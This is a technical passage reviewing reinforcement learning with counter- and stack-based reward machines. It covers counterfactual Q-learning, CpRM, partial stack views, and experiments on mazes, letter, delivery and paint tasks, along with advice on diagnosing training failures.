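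This condition is stricter than necessary, and the maze fails it. Suppose two agents are returning through the same cell with the same top symbol, one with three moves left and the other with five. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, but their best move is the same. Varricchione and colleagues nevertheless say their approach shows that the top symbol is enough in the maze. Their proof requires only that the actions match, so the designer can drop the condition on values and check that each group has at least one action that is best in all its states. A top-k policy can match the optimum in every product state if and only if every group has such an action.

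Even the corrected test requires solving the large product that the small policy was meant to avoid. A designer can run the test on a small maze, but needs a separate argument to extend the result to a larger one.

In their preprint, Varricchione and colleagues demonstrate the loss with a paint-cleaning task. Each episode starts with one to five paint symbols on the stack, one per stain. The agent can request i units of soap at a cost of i/(i + 1), so one large request costs less than several small ones. For five stains, requesting all five units at once costs 0.83, while requesting them one at a time costs 2.5.

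Five agents each trained for 500 episodes, with the number of visible stack symbols, k, ranging from one to five. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the agent that saw all five learned the best policy. An agent that sees one symbol cannot tell one stain from five. If unused soap is wasted, its best policy is always to request five units, at a cost of 0.83 per episode. The average cost is 0.71 when the whole stack is visible, and seeing four symbols brings it to within 0.01 of that, so a small increase in k can recover most of the loss.

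Counter machines also let an agent act on less than the full memory. In the letter task, the agent can choose its best move from the machine state and the result of the zero test, without knowing the exact count. Varricchione and colleagues gave their counter agents the exact values, so their experiments compare top-symbol policies with full counter policies, not with the smallest policies that counters allow.

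Hiding symbols also removes the guarantee that Q-learning will find the best top-k policy. When the machine removes the top symbol, the agent's next view depends on a symbol it couldn't see, so the views alone don't form an MDP. Recursive Q-learning, the method of Hahn and colleagues, instead replaces the stack with the expected reward from each exit of the current call.

*Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) proposes Adaptive Stacking, in which the agent learns to choose which k past observations to keep. In one test, a colour at the start of a corridor of length L indicates which way to turn at the end. An agent that keeps only its latest observations needs L + 2 of them, while one that chooses what to keep needs two. This "stack" is a small set of observations, not a pushdown stack, so it doesn't track an unbounded route.

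### Updating every counter value from one step

Counterfactual Q-learning, introduced by Bester and colleagues, extends counterfactual experience from machine states to counter values. After each move, the learner works out what would have happened if the machine had been in a different configuration:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes the next state s′ and its events.
2. For every working machine state u and every combination c of counter values, the algorithm computes the reward r and next configuration ⟨u′, c′⟩ that the machine would have produced.
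3. It moves the estimate for ⟨s, u, c⟩ and action a towards r plus γ times the best estimate at ⟨s′, u′, c′⟩. If the task or episode would have ended, it uses r alone.
4. It then updates the machine's real configuration.

In the letter task, suppose the agent steps onto C before it has seen any As. The real configuration doesn't change, but the algorithm also updates the estimates for an agent that has one, two or more Cs left. The agent can therefore learn the final stage before it has completed the first.

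The published pseudocode loops over counter values from 1 to Γ. As written, it would never update the configuration in which the letter machine gives its reward, because the counter is then 0. Starting the loop at 0 avoids this.

Each step then needs |U| × (Γ + 1)ᵏ updates, where |U| is the number of working machine states and k is the number of counters. With Γ = 200, that is 402 updates for the letter machine and 121,203 for the mail machine, which has three states and two counters. Bester and colleagues suggest using only counter values that have already occurred. If there are at most three letters, the mail machine's counters take about ten combinations of values in normal play, so this reduces the number of updates to about 30 per step.

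Bester and colleagues prove that the method converges under the same conditions as Q-learning. The proof assumes that the environment's next state depends only on s and a. The letter task breaks this assumption because the agent doesn't see N. If N is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, an agent that has seen one A finds a B on its next visit with probability 1/3, while an agent that has seen three is certain to find one. The algorithm copies an observed B to every counter value, so it uses the wrong probabilities for some of them.

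This does little harm in the letter task, because the agent should return to the same cell in either case. It could matter in a task where the best choice depends on how likely the B is. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't have this problem, because it updates only the real count.

Varricchione and colleagues adapted the method to stacks. Their algorithm, CpRM, keeps a list of every stack that has occurred and, at each step, updates every pair of a machine state and a listed stack. The list grows during training, so each step takes longer. With two working states and 100,000 listed stacks, one step requires 200,000 updates.

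### Letter sequences

In their first experiment, Bester and colleagues used a version of the letter task with N As, one B, one C and N Ds. Over 40 independent trials, the counting machine needed far fewer steps to learn the task than ordinary reward machines, with or without extra rewards for progress.

The ordinary method used a separate machine and learned a separate policy for each N, while the counting machine covered all values of N at once. One ordinary machine can cover every N up to a limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a counter.

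Bester's thesis makes the fairer comparison, between a counting machine and the finite machine that imitates it. It proves that when episode length is capped, the two generate equivalent counterfactual experiences, so an agent needs the same number of environment steps with either. Experiments that trained agents for 100,000 steps on the letter and mail tasks confirmed this. Both counterfactual methods clearly beat ordinary Q-learning, with a larger margin on the mail task, which an agent is less likely to complete by chance. The speedup came from the counterfactual updates rather than the counter, which made the machine smaller.

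In 2025, Varricchione and colleagues used Bester and colleagues' code to rerun the letter task with six agents. Two used a counter, one with ordinary Q-learning and the other with counterfactual Q-learning. The other four used a stack and saw either only the top symbol or the whole stack, again with either kind of learning.

The two CpRM agents learned fastest. The ordinary Q-learning agent that saw only the top stack symbol learned about as fast as the counter agent with counterfactual updates. The ordinary Q-learning agents that saw the exact count or the whole stack improved only towards the end of training and didn't catch up. Seeing less of the machine's memory therefore helped about as much as counterfactual updates did.

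### Mazes with one or more treasures

The same six agents then trained in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. Each episode ended when it reached a fixed limit on steps or wall-clock time.

| Agent | 5 by 5 | 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Top symbol, ordinary Q-learning | Learned | Learned |
| Whole stack, ordinary Q-learning | Learned | Failed |
| Top symbol or whole stack, CpRM | Conflicting reports | Ran out of time |
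| Counter, ordinary Q-learning | Learned | Failed |
| Counter, counterfactual Q-learning | Failed | Failed |

For the CpRM agents, Varricchione and colleagues report success in the smallest maze in a figure caption but no success in the main text.

The counter agents had to perform exponentially many additions to store a route as a number, and counterfactual learning also required an update for each of exponentially many counter values. These agents often ran out of time before finishing an episode, so their failure is weak evidence of how many environment steps they would need.

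A program could avoid the repeated additions by calculating the new number directly. But the agent would still need a table with one row for every route, like the agent that saw the whole stack, which also failed in the larger mazes. If the counter agent saw only the latest move on the route, it would have the same small table as the top-symbol agent.

In a harder version, the agent finds a safe location and then collects several treasures, retracing its steps to the safe location after each one. When it has found them all, it retraces its original route to the start. The stack suits this task because the original route can stay at the bottom while the machine adds and removes each treasure route above it.

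Varricchione and colleagues trained only the two stack agents with ordinary Q-learning, because they expected the others to run out of time. The top-symbol agent learned the task in both a 10 by 10 and a 20 by 20 maze, while the whole-stack agent learned it in neither. Episodes could run longer than in the one-treasure maze, so comparing results across the two tasks doesn't show which is harder to learn.

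### Deliveries and hierarchical training

In the delivery task, the stack lists the stops by type of location, such as a shopping mall followed by a clothing store. The 20-by-20 grid can contain several locations of each type.

An agent can find a shorter route if it sees its next two stops instead of only the next one. Suppose the nearest mall is three steps away but ten steps from the nearest clothing store, while another mall is five steps away and one step from a clothing store. An agent that sees only "mall" would probably go to the nearest mall and need 13 steps for both stops. If it also sees "clothing store", it can choose the other mall and finish in six.

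Varricchione and colleagues also trained agents hierarchically. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, and a separate policy, called an option, carries it out. The options see only the top symbol, while the high-level policy can see more. With eight deliveries in both training and testing, the results were:

| Visible stack | Ordinary Q-learning | CpRM | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top symbol | Learned | Learned | Learned |
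| Top two symbols | Failed | Learned | Learned, and faster than with one symbol |
| Whole stack | Stayed at the lowest reward | Learned | Completed the task less consistently |

CpRM was the fastest method here, although it ran out of time in the mazes. The delivery lists come from a fixed set, so few different stacks occur. With ten possible lists of eight stops, for example, there are at most 81 stacks, including the empty one. In the mazes, the agent creates new stacks by exploring.

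In another experiment, the agents trained on four deliveries and then had to make eight. Those with CpRM learned to do this quickly, and the hierarchical agents managed it by the end of training. Agents with ordinary Q-learning improved but didn't complete the longer task. Seeing two symbols instead of one no longer helped the hierarchical agent learn faster. Varricchione and colleagues think the shorter training episodes gave it too little experience of the larger set of views.

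All the agents in this experiment saw only the top one or two symbols of the stack, which helps explain why they could handle longer lists. A stack with eight stops can look the same as one with four if only the top is visible. An agent with a table indexed by the whole stack would start each test in a row it had never updated. The experiment therefore supports hiding the rest of the stack when training tasks are shorter than the real ones, provided that the hidden symbols don't affect the best action.

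### Neural networks

A neural network can take a counter value or stack symbols as input and estimate values for configurations it has never encountered. The agent then doesn't need a separate table row for each configuration, but it loses the convergence guarantee of tabular Q-learning. A network trained on counts up to 3 may give poor estimates at a count of 30.

Bester and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, on a task with one item of mail. Over ten trials of 12,000 steps each, counterfactual learning with a counting machine performed about as well as with an ordinary reward machine. This was expected because the two methods are equivalent when a task doesn't use the counter. The counterfactual learners trained on more samples per update than the ordinary network, in proportion to the number of machine states, so part of any advantage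 over it could come from the extra computation. Bester later reported success with counting machines and neural networks on a continuous control problem in a thesis.

Varricchione and colleagues tested a stack in a continuous environment, using the task of touching numbered balls and then matching the stored "even" and "odd" symbols. They compared three agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural-network policies:

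- The first received the machine state and the top stack symbol.
- The second received neither.
- The third also received neither, but had a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next.

On a 17 by 17 map, the stack-machine agent learned quickly. The recurrent agent improved but remained inconsistent, and the ordinary PPO agent improved only near the end. On a 20 by 20 map, only the stack-machine agent learned the task, completing it consistently from the 20th training episode.

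The machine made the problem much easier, because in the second phase the top symbol on its stack identified the next ball to touch. The recurrent agent had to discover both the rule and what to remember. The experiment also did not test an agent with an ordinary reward machine, although a finite machine can express this task and give the same hints. The experiment therefore shows that a correct machine helps, but not that a stack in particular does.

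Varricchione and colleagues also tried counterfactual updates in this environment. PPO can't use them because it learns only from the current policy's experience, so they switched to soft actor-critic. Training didn't finish within the server's time limit.

### Finding out why training failed

A low learning curve can have several causes that need different remedies. One is a table so large that the agent keeps reaching rows it has rarely or never updated. The whole-stack delivery agent, whose reward stayed at the minimum, fits this pattern. A designer can check for this problem by recording how often the agent returns to the same row, and then try a smaller view or counterfactual updates.

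If the agent sees too little of the machine's memory, its learning curve usually rises and then levels off below the optimum, as in the paint task. More training doesn't help, but showing the agent one more symbol may. On a small version of the task, the designer can compute the optimum with value iteration and compare the agent's result with it.

In the mazes, an agent could fail by reaching the time limit because its updates were too slow, even if its policy was improving. Recording whether each episode ended because of success, a wrong move, the step limit or the time limit helps distinguish such failures from poor learning.

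An agent can also do well in training and fail on larger counts. In the 2025 letter task, large counts are so rare that a good average is almost no evidence of good performance at N = 20. The designer should test larger values separately and give the agent enough steps to finish.

These checks matter because the published experiments cover a narrow range of conditions. Most use small grids, and the largest maze has only 400 cells. Varricchione and colleagues gave their agents finished machines and left automatic construction to future work. No later study seems to have trained agents with stack machines learned from data, where a mistake in the machine could also cause the failure. Before changing the learning algorithm, the designer can check for such a mistake by replaying recorded runs through the machine and comparing its rewards with the intended ones.
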